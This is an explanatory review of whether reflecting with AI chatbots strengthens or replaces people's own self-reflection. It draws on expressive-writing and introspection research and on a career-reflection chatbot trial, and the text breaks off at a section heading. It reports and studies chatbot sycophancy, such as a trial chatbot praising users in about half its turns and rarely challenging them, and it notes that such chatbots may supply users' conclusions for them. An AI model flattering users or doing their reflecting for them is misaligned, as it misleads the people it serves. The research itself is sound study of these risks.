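# Whether reflecting with an AI strengthens or replaces a person's own self-reflection

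## What would it mean for an AI to strengthen or replace self-reflection?

Self-reflection is the deliberate examination of one's own thoughts, feelings, values and conduct. People do it in diaries, in conversation with friends and in therapy, and many now do it with AI chatbots. They might use a chatbot to keep a journal, or to talk through a decision they cannot settle or a belief they have begun to doubt. This may help them understand themselves better and reason better on their own, but the chatbot may instead do the reflecting for them, so that they get worse at it or never improve.

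A hypothetical nurse has worked on the same hospital ward for eleven years and is thinking of leaving. She likes her patients, but she is tired, and a nearby clinic has offered her a job with regular hours. She cannot tell whether she wants the job or only a rest. She types all this into a chatbot and asks for help.

The chatbot might ask what she has already considered and what was different about her last good week on the ward. It might offer two possible explanations: the shifts have worn her out and she would enjoy the work again on a better rota, or she has outgrown the work and her tiredness is a sign of that. Or it might tell her that she really wants someone to see how much she gives, rather than a new job.

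The same model could produce any of these replies. Which one it gives depends largely on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation begins, and on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. If the nurse had sounded eager to leave, a sycophantic chatbot might well have told her that she really wanted to leave. Instructions do not reliably remove sycophancy. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, coded the conversations of a career-reflection chatbot whose prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, and found praise or reassurance in about half of its turns.

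The nurse wants insight, a conclusion about herself that she understands and can explain, such as "It's the nights I dread, because I was fine in the spring when I worked days." She may instead ruminate, going over her troubles repeatedly without reaching new understanding or action. The two can look much the same from the outside, and for years a standard questionnaire did not separate them. *Private self-consciousness and the five-factor model of personality* (1999) argued that the questionnaire combined two unrelated dispositions, one ruminative and one reflective.

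Asking for help also involves cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person to save effort. Psychologists use the term broadly, and *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) applies it both to tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and to setting a phone reminder. If the nurse has the chatbot compare two pension schemes, she offloads arithmetic and loses little. Asking it what she wants from her working life is a different kind of request. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skill, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) describe the difference as one between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill.

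Scaffolding is temporary help that leaves the central mental work to the person, while substitution does that work for them. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into a rule for educational software, "scaffold, do not substitute", and argued that it applies to any system that mediates human thinking. Their data are 49 essays by secondary-school students in Switzerland, so extending the rule from homework to a nurse's reflection on their career relies on argument rather than data.

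By these definitions, the question about her last good week is scaffolding, and telling her what she really wants is substitution. The pair of readings is harder to classify. The chatbot noticed for her that being tired of shifts is different from being tired of nursing, but she still has to find out which is true of her. Whether the reply is a substitute depends on which of these was the central work. People who disagree about whether a given reply substitutes for reflection often disagree about which part of the task mattered.

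### Three outcomes that come apart

Arguments about AI and self-reflection tend to slide between three outcomes. One is the quality of the reflection during the session: how clear, honest and well reasoned it is while the AI is there. Another is reflective capacity, meaning how well the person can reflect later without the AI. The last is authorship, the relation a person has to a view that is their own because they weighed and accepted the reasons for it. (Philosophers dispute how much weighing that takes.)

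Riva and colleagues make a similar distinction for the workplace, between what a person can do with an AI and what the person retains. They hold that better performance with an AI does not by itself show that the person has become more capable. In one high-school experiment they review, a chatbot tutor raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their exam performance by 17% once they lost access to it.

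Experimenters have studied authorship less, and the vocabulary is unsettled. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its title phrase as "the capacity to interpret and make meaning of one's experiences autonomously", which combines an ability with a form of independence. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on computing and the self, puts risks to agency and autonomy in one category and risks to identity and authorship in another. Keeping them separate makes sense because the nurse could do well on either and badly on the other.

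If the nurse accepts the chatbot's announcement about why she is unhappy, she may finish the evening with a clearer, better-written account than she would have produced alone. But she has had no practice at producing one, and if a colleague asks why she believes it, she may have little to say except that it sounded right. If she instead checks the chatbot's interpretation about shifts against the months when she worked days, finds that it fits and can say why, she has a fair claim to the view even though the idea came from a machine. It is still unclear whether she could come up with such an idea herself next time. If she answers the chatbot's questions honestly, she may end the night with half-finished thoughts that any rater would score poorly, but get better at working out for herself why she is unhappy.

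Writing a reflection in the first person does not guarantee that people will see it as their own. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's troubling thoughts in the first person and in a more positive light. Many participants still took the text as advice from outside, and one complained that the AI "knows nothing about me beyond the written text".

### A test for strengthening and replacement

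An AI strengthens self-reflection if people who used it do better than a comparison group when researchers later measure their self-reflection with the AI unavailable. It replaces self-reflection if what people produce with the AI improves while their unaided reflection stalls or declines.

Imagine that researchers recruit 500 nurses and randomly split them into five groups. Each nurse first writes a page alone about a hard choice. Four of the groups then spend several evenings reflecting on their careers, each group with a different kind of help, and hand in what they have written. A month later, all the nurses write alone again, this time about a new choice. Raters who don't know the nurses' groups score each page from 0 to 10 on whether the nurse considers alternatives, draws on real episodes and notices what counts against the answer she prefers.

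**Invented scores, for illustration only**

| Group | Alone, before | Product of the sessions | Alone, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection task | 5.0 | none | 5.2 |
| Written questions on a form | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot that asks | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Chatbot that offers readings | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot that tells | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

The chatbot that tells produces by far the best writing during the sessions, but a month later its users score lowest, 0.3 points below where they started and 0.5 below the nurses who did nothing. This counts as replacement, and would still count if their score had stayed at 5.0, because their writing in the sessions was three points better than their unaided writing and none of that gain carried over.

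The nurses whose chatbot asked questions improved by 1.3 points, and those who filled in the form improved by 0.6, so the chatbot strengthened reflection by 0.7 points relative to the form. The nurses whose chatbot offered readings also improved by 0.6, so that chatbot added nothing beyond what the form did. Without a comparison group, all of their improvement would have seemed to come from the chatbot.

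The data don't measure whether each nurse's conclusion was her own. To find out, the researchers would have to go back and ask each nurse to defend her conclusion in her own words, and see whether she could give reasons for it or only repeat a sentence she remembered.

We also can't tell from the scores whether replacement is bad. Someone who faces a decision like this once in ten years might reasonably care more about getting it right than about getting better at deciding. Losing the ability to decide matters most when they will need it again without a chatbot, or need it to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

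The timing of an unaided test also affects how its results can be interpreted. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants used an AI briefly and then had to work without it straight away. They did worse, but nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted hours or days. Riva and colleagues point out that a drop measured right after withdrawal may partly reflect lost motivation, or people adjusting to changed conditions. This is why the invented trial includes a month's gap and a new topic.

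### Compared with what?

Whether reflecting with a chatbot is "better" depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with no reflection at all shows whether setting time aside to think does any good, which is an easy test for a chatbot to pass. Comparing it with solitary writing is a harder test. The best-controlled version uses a matched written exercise, which asks much the same reflective questions on a form that does not reply, so any difference must come from the replies. Nepal and colleagues observe that a form accepts whatever the user types, whereas a chatbot can ask for more after a thin answer or bring up what the person said the day before. They also observe that the form costs almost nothing to run, so a chatbot that merely equals it is hard to justify.

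Their data come from a trial that made this comparison. Participants reflected on their careers over four days. Some talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while the others answered nearly identical questions in a plain survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so it is unlikely that one group simply put in more effort. The same researchers say that most studies of AI reflection tools are short and small and have no comparison group.

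A friend or a therapist sets a different standard again. A friend who has known the nurse for years may remember that she said the same things in 2019, but may also have their own reasons for wanting her to stay. A therapist is trained, but charges a fee and may have a waiting list. If she would otherwise have talked to one of them, the chatbot has to do as well as they would, but if she would have lain awake, it should be compared with that. Identical replies from a chatbot can therefore strengthen one person's reflection and weaken another's, depending on what the chatbot displaced.

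### Why feeling insightful is weak evidence

The feeling of insight tracks the truth well only for certain kinds of problem, so simply asking people whether the session gave them an insight is unreliable. In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults worked on word puzzles with one right answer and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each response, they rated the strength of any flash of insight that came with it. These ratings accounted for 35% of the variation in whether puzzle answers were correct, but only 3% of the variation in how creative independent judges found the unusual uses.

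The same paper reanalyses diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their best ideas. Six months later, the writers rated the ideas that had first come with an "Aha!" lower than they had at the time (4.59 on a seven-point scale, down from 5.07), while the physicists rated theirs higher. Deciding whether to leave nursing seems more like the writers' kind of problem, since there is no correct answer to check against. But this is an inference, because neither study asked people for conclusions about themselves.

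The feeling of insight can also become attached to the wrong idea. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people statements such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" with the last word scrambled. Participants rated a statement truer when unscrambling the word gave them an aha moment (7.21 against 6.35 on a 12-point scale), and a second large sample showed a similar gap. In a further experiment, a ten-second pause between the puzzle and the statement lowered ratings by about a point. The effects of the aha moments were small, and the feeling does have some value. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, deliberately induced false insights felt weaker than true ones. Still, solving an anagram can produce a sense of insight, and reading a well-written paragraph presumably can too.

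Replies that tell people about themselves also tend to seem more accurate than they are. Under the Barnum effect, which psychologists have studied since 1949, people accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as uniquely true of themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that the effect extended to made-up predictions from an AI, which people judged more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive. "You want someone to see how much you give" would fit most of the nurses in the hospital. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a way to check such replies. A model receives a few facts about a user and answers questions such as what stresses that user most in life, and an evaluator compares each claim in the answer with those facts. The nurse has no such evaluator, and when a sycophantic chatbot agrees with her, it may give her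 what *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) calls "the illusion of intersubjective validation", the sense that another mind has looked at her situation and seen the same thing.

### The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale

Researchers often measure self-reflection and insight with the questionnaire in *The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale* (Grant, Franklin and Langford, 2002). People rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 6. Twelve concern self-reflection, defined as inspecting and evaluating one's thoughts, feelings and behaviour ("I frequently examine my feelings"). The other eight concern insight, defined as clarity in understanding them ("I usually know why I feel the way I do"). Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "My behavior often puzzles me" lowers the insight score.

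The questionnaire gives consistent results. In the original sample of 260 psychology students, answers to the items within each part were closely correlated, and 28 students who took it twice, seven weeks apart, gave fairly similar answers both times. The psychologists had expected people who reflect more to report more insight, but they found no correlation in the first sample (−.03) and a negative one among 121 further students (−.31). Students with higher self-reflection scores tended to report more anxiety and stress, while those with higher insight scores tended to report less.

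*The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale* reports that the 37 students who regularly kept a diary of their thoughts and feelings scored higher on self-reflection than the other 84, but slightly lower on insight (25.4 against 27.1). The paper suggests that some diarists may have got stuck examining their reactions instead of working towards a solution. But the diarists had chosen to keep diaries, so the habit may not explain the difference. Perhaps people who understand themselves less well are more likely to start a diary. Evidence that a chatbot gets people to reflect more would therefore not be enough to show that it gives them insight.

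The scale is still used, and according to *Psychometric properties of the self-reflection and insight scale (revised)*, it is one of two English-language self-assessments that researchers recommend for healthcare professionals. But it records what people believe about their own self-knowledge. If the nurse accepts the chatbot's account of what she really wants, she can agree strongly that she knows why she feels the way she does, and her insight score will rise whether or not the account is true. None of the 20 items covers where an explanation came from or whether she could have reached it alone. A fall in the score is also ambiguous, since someone who has begun to look at herself honestly may find her behaviour more puzzling than before.

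Nepal and colleagues measured insight by marking each turn in the transcripts where a participant drew a conclusion about themselves from experience. Their two human coders agreed only moderately on which turns qualified. They also asked participants afterwards how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves. About two thirds of the 106 written answers described no change, although nine in ten participants had found the activities at least somewhat engaging.

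## How well do people reflect without an AI?

A chatbot that helps people reflect has to improve on what they can do alone with a pen and some spare time. Decades of psychology research suggest this standard is not very high. Writing about one's troubles brings a small benefit on average, and people are often wrong about why they feel or choose as they do.

### Expressive writing

The best-studied form of unaided reflection is expressive writing, which the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s. Baikie and Wilhelm (2005) describe the usual procedure in *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing*. Participants write for 15 to 20 minutes about their deepest thoughts and feelings on the most traumatic experience of their life or another important emotional issue, without stopping or worrying about spelling or grammar. The instructions suggest connecting the topic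 to their relationships, their past or future, or the person they would like to be. Participants do this three to five times, often on consecutive days, and may change topic between sessions. Nobody comments on what they write. A control group writes factually about a neutral topic, such as a room or the day's plans, and researchers compare the two groups' health and mood weeks or months later.

*Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology* describes the first experiment, in which 46 students wrote for 15 minutes on each of four days. Some wrote only about the facts of a traumatic event, some only about their feelings, and some about both, while a control group wrote about trivial topics. The students who wrote about both facts and feelings made fewer visits to the health centre over the following months.

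Larger collections of studies have found smaller effects. Baikie and Wilhelm cite an early meta-analysis of 13 studies of healthy people, which found an average benefit of 0.47 standard deviations. In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 studies and found an average correlation of .075 between writing and better outcomes, equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (Guo, 2023) pooled 31 randomised trials with 4,012 participants and found that writing reduced these symptoms by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen writer would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if writing did nothing.

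Even this small effect is disputed. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) count three meta-analyses that found a benefit and three that found none, including Reinhold's (2018), which covered 39 studies of depressive symptoms. In Rude and colleagues' own trial, 833 students wrote on three days, and the standard instructions did no better than writing about how they used their time. Instructions that also encouraged students to accept their emotions did better than both, but only among students who wrote longer essays. The researchers treat length as a sign of engagement, but they could not randomly assign engagement, so the students who wrote more may have differed in other ways too.

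The results for healthcare workers are a little more encouraging. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a systematic review, reports fairly consistent benefits for depression and post-traumatic stress but less for anxiety. In one study it covers, average depression scores fell from 3.93 to 3.03, while anxiety scores barely changed.

People usually feel worse straight after writing, and Guo found an improvement only at follow-up. A company that judged its journaling app by how users felt at the end of each session would probably drop the exercise. Writing may also do lasting harm to some people. Baikie and Wilhelm cite two trials in which it made things worse, one with adult survivors of childhood abuse and the other with eight Vietnam veterans who had post-traumatic stress disorder.

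Psychologists disagree about why expressive writing works when it does. Releasing emotion is unlikely to be the reason, because writing about feelings alone helps less than writing about both the feelings and the event. Pennebaker originally proposed that holding back painful thoughts strains the body and that writing relieves the strain. But in one experiment, people who wrote about a trauma they had already told others about did as well as people who had kept theirs secret.

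Another proposal is that writing helps people form a coherent account of what happened. Researchers used a computer program to count words in participants' essays and found that people whose health improved tended to use words such as "because" and "realise" more often as the sessions went on. This fits the proposal, but people who were recovering anyway may have found it easier to explain what had happened to them.

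A coherent account can still be false. In another experiment that Baikie and Wilhelm describe, people's physical health also improved after they wrote about traumas they had never gone through. The meta-analyses also measure outcomes such as symptoms and doctor's visits rather than insight. So expressive writing might help the nurse from the earlier example feel better without helping her work out whether she wants to leave her ward.

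### Reflection and rumination

Writing about bad experiences seems to be better than only thinking about them. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues in which students spent equal amounts of time either writing or thinking about the worst experience of their lives. Four weeks later, the writers reported higher life satisfaction, better mental health and fewer physical symptoms. There were only twenty writers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. One possible reason is that writing thoughts down makes it easier to notice when they repeat.

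In a 1999 paper, Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell tried to explain why people who paid a lot of attention to their own thoughts and feelings seemed to know themselves better but were also more distressed. They argued that people attend to themselves for two different reasons. Some do it because they feel threatened or wronged or have lost something, which is rumination, and others do it out of curiosity, which is reflection. Rumination was associated with neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, while reflection was associated with openness to new ideas and experiences.

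If this is right, simply encouraging people to reflect more could backfire. A worried person who sets aside half an hour each evening to think about her job may spend it ruminating. She might need a different way of thinking about the problem more than extra time.

### Why it may matter who has the idea

Suppose the nurse realises that it is the night shifts she dreads. Research on memory and learning gives some reason to think she will get more out of working this out herself than out of hearing it from somebody else.

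People remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. In classic experiments that Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf published in 1978, participants either read a pair of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply the second word. They remembered more of the words they supplied than of the words they read. Sharon Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of the effect in 2007 and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

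Explaining something to oneself also helps people learn it, which is called the self-explanation effect. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues gave 24 American eighth-graders a passage about the circulation of the blood. Fourteen explained each line to themselves after reading it, while the other ten read the passage twice. Both groups took a test before and after the reading, and those who explained the passage improved more. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons between learners who had to explain things to themselves and learners who did not, and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations.

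Researchers do not appear to have tested either effect on self-knowledge. The experiments used word lists, textbook passages and problems, which mostly have right answers that the experimenter knows. A pupil who misunderstands how the heart works may find that the next paragraph of the textbook contradicts them, but the nurse has no text to check her idea about herself against. If that idea is mistaken, having thought of it herself may make it harder to forget. The two effects suggest that she would remember and understand her own conclusion better than one she was given, but not that it would be more accurate.

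### How people get their own reasons wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

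Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by coming up with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way rather than by observing the cause. When people are right, it is because the theory happens to be correct.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings case as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. One might say, for instance, that a shopper knew she liked the feel of the last pair but didn't know what had made her like it. But this is of limited help to someone like the nurse, who already knows that she is unhappy and wants to know why.

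Some later experiments are harder to dismiss. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) examined how people explain choices they never made. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch and gave reasons. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

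This complicates the check on authorship described earlier, in which researchers ask a nurse to defend her conclusion in her own words. If people can fluently defend a choice they never made, some can presumably do the same for a conclusion that a chatbot gave them. Although a nurse who can give no reasons has probably not made the conclusion her own, giving reasons doesn't show that she has, because she may have thought of them only when asked.

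Analysing one's reasons can also lead to worse choices. In the first study in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was .55 for students who only tasted the jams before rating them, and .11 for those who also wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In the second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every feature of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's.

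Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, then base their choice on those reasons, which may have little to do with how much they like the thing. Rating every feature has a different drawback, because each option turns out to have something in its favour and they all start to look alike.

People may have no good reason to agree with experts about jam. An experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoids this objection by measuring people's own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. The researchers concede that analysis might sometimes leave people better informed and less impulsive, but they argue that it can spoil the satisfactory preferences people often form when left alone. This is plausible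 for posters, but the nurse has no settled preference to spoil, and her decision involves pay, hours and a pension as well as taste.

Instead of looking inward, people can look at what they do. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on the subject, discusses introspection and self-perception, which means inferring one's feelings and traits from one's own behaviour. The nurse would be using self-perception if she checked whether she had looked at job advertisements during the months she worked days.

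### Does reflection improve belief?

Philosophers also disagree about how much reflection helps. *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (Nagel, 2024) contrasts the views of Ernest Sosa and Hilary Kornblith. Sosa holds that reflecting on our beliefs can make us more reliable in forming them, and he considers the knowledge we gain this way more admirable than instinctive "animal knowledge". Kornblith replies that we check our beliefs with the same fallible minds that formed them. When we ask ourselves why we believe something, he argues, we tend to make up reasons that played no part in forming the belief, find them convincing and become more confident. He says that in a wide range of cases this process is "almost useless for improving our reliability".

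Much depends on whether the person reflecting brings in new evidence. If the nurse asks herself whether she is sure she has outgrown nursing, and searches her memory for signs that she has, Kornblith's description probably fits. If she rereads last year's diary and finds that she was happy in April, she has evidence she was not using before, and Sosa's claim looks much stronger.

Nagel shares many of Kornblith's doubts about solitary reflection but thinks reflection works better in company. People are lazy about looking for arguments against their own views but quite rigorous about judging other people's arguments. If someone spells out their reasons, others can find the faulty step. One of her examples is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Small groups do far better at it than individuals, even when their members begin by arguing over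 two wrong answers. Nagel notes that groups of like-minded people do not gain this benefit, which depends on disagreement.

Self-knowledge is a difficult case for this argument because, as Nagel observes, we normally take people's word about their own experiences and plans. If the nurse tells a friend that she is finished with nursing, the friend will probably believe her and ask about the clinic. A sycophantic chatbot would be no better, because it would not offer the disagreement that makes talking to someone else worthwhile. Nagel notes that training on human feedback can make chatbots more sycophantic.

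### What guided prompts add

Better questions can also help people reflect. In *Breaking Negative Cycles* by Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), 20 adults spent 15 days recording spoken journal entries about a situation they kept regretting or an unfulfilled wish. Every five days, they reread the transcripts, thought of other ways they could have acted and wrote plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". The participants did not use a chatbot.

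Ten participants answered open questions, such as "What could you have done differently?" The other ten answered more detailed questions based on a theory of the points at which a person can influence an emotion, from deciding whether to enter a situation to managing the reaction once it has started.

The participants with detailed questions came up with more alternatives (an average of 3.59 versus 2.03) and wrote nearly twice as many plans (6.53 versus 3.33). They also reported carrying out about one more plan in each five-day period. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on their journals. In interviews, people in the free-form group more often described getting stuck, and one said, "I often repeated myself".

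The results for reflective capacity are much less clear. Both groups scored higher at the end on a questionnaire about coping flexibility, which is the ability to notice that a way of coping is not working and try another. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and without a group that kept no journal, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from journaling. People may also write more plans when they are asked more questions because there is more to fill in. The p-values for the number of alternatives and plans are below one in a billion, which is implausible with ten people per group, so the analysis probably counted repeated entries by the same person as if they came from different people.

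Research on expressive writing provides a similar hint. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* reports that Reinhold's meta-analysis found larger effects when the instructions set a more specific topic. Specific questions seem likely to help people get past the point where they would otherwise repeat themselves, although neither study measured whether people understood themselves better.

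### What a helper could add or take over

The errors people make when reflecting alone suggest what a helper that replies could offer beyond a fixed set of questions, and trials can test whether chatbots offer it. A helper could remember that the nurse has made the same complaint three evenings in a row and ask what she would do if it were true. It could also ask her to recall a week that does not fit her explanation, or argue for staying when she has talked only about leaving, which her friends may be too polite to do.

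It is less clear whether a helper could identify the nurse's real reasons. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people explain themselves with commonsense theories about what makes people unhappy. A chatbot has learned plenty of these theories from human writing, but its only information about her life is what she has typed. Its explanation will probably be better written than hers, but it may be no more accurate.

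If she accepts it, she also misses the work of finding an explanation and fitting it to what she remembers. Research on generation and self-explanation suggests that this work helps people understand and retain their conclusions, and it may be part of what makes expressive writing useful. She may lose very little if she would otherwise have spent the evening going over the same grievance, but more if she would have written for three evenings and worked out for herself that the nights were the reason.

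## Does reflecting with a chatbot do more than writing alone?

Only a few randomised trials have compared a chatbot with a written form containing nearly the same questions. The chatbot did about as well as the form in most of them and slightly worse in the most thorough one.

### Four days of career reflection

The most thorough trial is the four-day career programme described earlier, which Serena Soh, Subigya Nepal, Noah Vinoya and Gabriella Harari reported in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* (2026). They ran it twice in 2025, first with 165 university and community college students with an average age of about 21. For the second run, they recruited 277 people in their mid-twenties through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 224 completed the trial.

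Participants filled in a questionnaire and then answered short daily surveys for four days as a baseline. Over the next four days they did one activity a day. On the first day they chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills. They then picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three steps with dates, and finally imagined their future selves and the people who could support them. One group did the activities in conversation with GPT-4o. The other typed answers into a survey and ended each activity by summarising their main themes. Everyone took another questionnaire at the end and one more a month later.

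The daily surveys suggested that the programme helped both groups. Nepal and colleagues list how the groups differed in the larger run. They give each difference as β, a standardised measure in which a negative value means the chatbot users scored lower.

| Outcome | Chatbot users compared with writers (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring a chosen direction in depth | −.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −.07 |
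| Making career commitments | −.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −.05 |
| Feeling that life has purpose and meaning | −.08 |
| Career doubt | +.04 |
| Career flexibility | +.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

The chatbot users' mood also improved less from day to day during the activities. But all of these gaps are small. A β of −.08 means a difference of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers scaled the group variable. If you picked one person at random from each group, the chatbot user would score lower about 52% to 55% of the time. The differences were not statistically significant in the smaller student run, and the researchers had not named career doubt in advance as a main outcome.

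So the trial gives little reason to think that chatbots do much harm to people's career plans. More usefully, it found that four conversations of about twenty minutes each, with a chatbot that could respond to everything people said, did no better than filling in a form on most of what the programme was meant to improve.

### Is less commitment a loss?

The chatbot users scored lower on settling on an option, which is a worse result by the programme's own standard. Soh describes the project's purpose as helping young adults identify and pursue the career goals that suit them best. The questionnaires come from a theory of identity in which people explore their options, settle on one and come to feel that it is truly theirs.

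But someone can be too settled. Suppose the nurse in the earlier example starts the week sure that she wants the clinic job and ends it unsure, because she has remembered how much she enjoyed the spring. Her commitment score would fall, which would look like a step backwards. The chatbot users' greater flexibility and their wider exploration a month later are consistent with this kind of change. The exploration result is the largest in the table. Soh and colleagues did not say whether they considered these two differences good or bad.

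Other results fit the more favourable interpretation less well. If the chatbot had made people think harder about their plans, they should have scored higher on exploring a chosen direction in depth, but they scored lower. They also reported less sense of purpose. Honest uncertainty can be unpleasant, so this doesn't rule that interpretation out, but it does mean the uncertainty had a downside.

"Identifying with one's commitments" is the item closest to authorship because it measures whether a choice feels like one's own. But it measures only that feeling, and nobody asked participants the reasons for their plans.

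In a computer count of participants' words, the chatbot users' writing contained more language associated with insight (β = .14) than the other group's. It also contained more tentative language and more language of certainty (β = .19 for each), which do not usually go together. Nepal and colleagues think people wavered in the middle of a conversation and settled by the end, so a count of the whole conversation included both. People may also simply use different words when they are talking to something that answers.

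### What happened in the conversations

The value of the chatbot users' doubts depends partly on where those doubts came from. To find out, Nepal and colleagues analysed all 17,930 turns of 185 people's conversations. Their team included all four of the trial's authors, so the analysis was not independent.

The researchers recorded which of nine things the chatbot did in each turn, such as asking an open question, restating what the person had said, praising or reassuring them, giving advice, challenging them or asking for a decision. It could do several of these in one turn. A challenge had to introduce a doubt that the participant had not raised. Asking someone to say more about a money worry they had mentioned, for example, counted as a follow-up question, not a challenge. For participants' turns, the researchers recorded whether the person was exploring, committing, changing their mind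 or describing a difficulty, how certain they sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether they expressed an insight.

Two people independently coded the same 200 turns. The researchers tested several language models on the turns where the two agreed, then used the best ones to code the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna Pro coded most of the categories, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 coded challenge and insight, which were the rarest and hardest to judge. The two people agreed rather poorly about what counted as a challenge (a kappa of .34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

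The chatbot praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns in the larger run. In the hand-coded sample, about 40% of this praise and reassurance was just a short opener such as "Great". The rate varied little with what participants said. It stayed between 48% and 57% whether they were weighing options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, though it rose to 67% after they committed to something. One participant wrote afterwards that the study had "just reaffirmed things I already knew".

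Laboratory experiments give reason to worry about chatbot sycophancy, but Nepal and colleagues found no sign that it affected the outcomes they measured. Participants who received praise in a quarter of the chatbot's turns fared about as well as those who received it in three quarters. People who had career doubts before the programme drew more praise from the chatbot, and once the researchers took this into account, praise was no longer associated with career doubt. Since everyone received some praise, the data cannot show how people would have done with none.

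The chatbot challenged participants in only 1.2% of turns, and never challenged 55% of them. It had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions in the larger run but not in the student run, where the rate was 1.1%. The human coders agreed poorly, so the true rate could be two or three times higher, but it would still be low.

This makes it less likely that the chatbot users became doubtful because of good arguments against their plans. It also limits what the trial can show about chatbots in general. Nagel's case for reasoning in company, described in the previous section, depends on disagreement. The chatbot in this trial hardly ever disagreed, so one that disagreed more often might do better than this one did when compared with a form, though it might also annoy people enough that they stop using it.

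In three quarters of the later sessions, the chatbot began by recalling what the person had decided the day before, which is one of its advantages over a form. But about 42% of its turns asked for two or more separate answers, much as a form does. On the third day, when people had to give details of three steps, it often bundled the questions together, which Nepal and colleagues compare to reading the written questionnaire aloud.

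Participants expressed most of their insights on the first day. About 14.6% of their turns contained an insight during the first activity, when they talked about their past, compared with 2.8% during the planning activities. The difference may be due more to the topics than to the chatbot, since people are less likely to discover things about themselves while deciding what to do by the end of March. The researchers coded only the conversations for insight, so it is unclear whether the people who wrote alone had more insights or fewer.

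### Did the chatbot do the reflecting?

Nepal and colleagues looked for cases where the chatbot answered the reflective questions on a participant's behalf, and found almost none. Across all the conversations, it gave long, unprompted advice only twice. Participants also rarely reused its wording. In the larger run, only two of their 6,491 turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with the chatbot's previous two turns. The researchers conclude that the participants did the reflecting throughout.

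This seems broadly right, and it means that the trial mostly tested a chatbot that supported people's own reflection rather than one that replaced it. But the chatbot may have done some of the interpreting for them. It restated or summed up what people had said in 84% of its turns, and the researchers' category for this includes both repeating and interpreting. In one of their examples, the chatbot tells someone that hard work and family support seem to be what keeps them going. That would be repetition if the person had already said so, but if they had only mentioned their mother and a night class, the chatbot drew the conclusion for them. The published figures do not separate the two, and a participant could accept such an interpretation without copying any of its wording.

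People who use a chatbot at home, without the trial's instructions, might also have a very different experience, because the chatbot has much more room to tell them what they think. The instructions kept the conversation to a fixed list of topics. In the larger run, they also limited the chatbot's replies to one or two sentences and told it to have participants summarise their own themes at the end. In the student run, the chatbot wrote the summary itself.

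### Being pressed to decide

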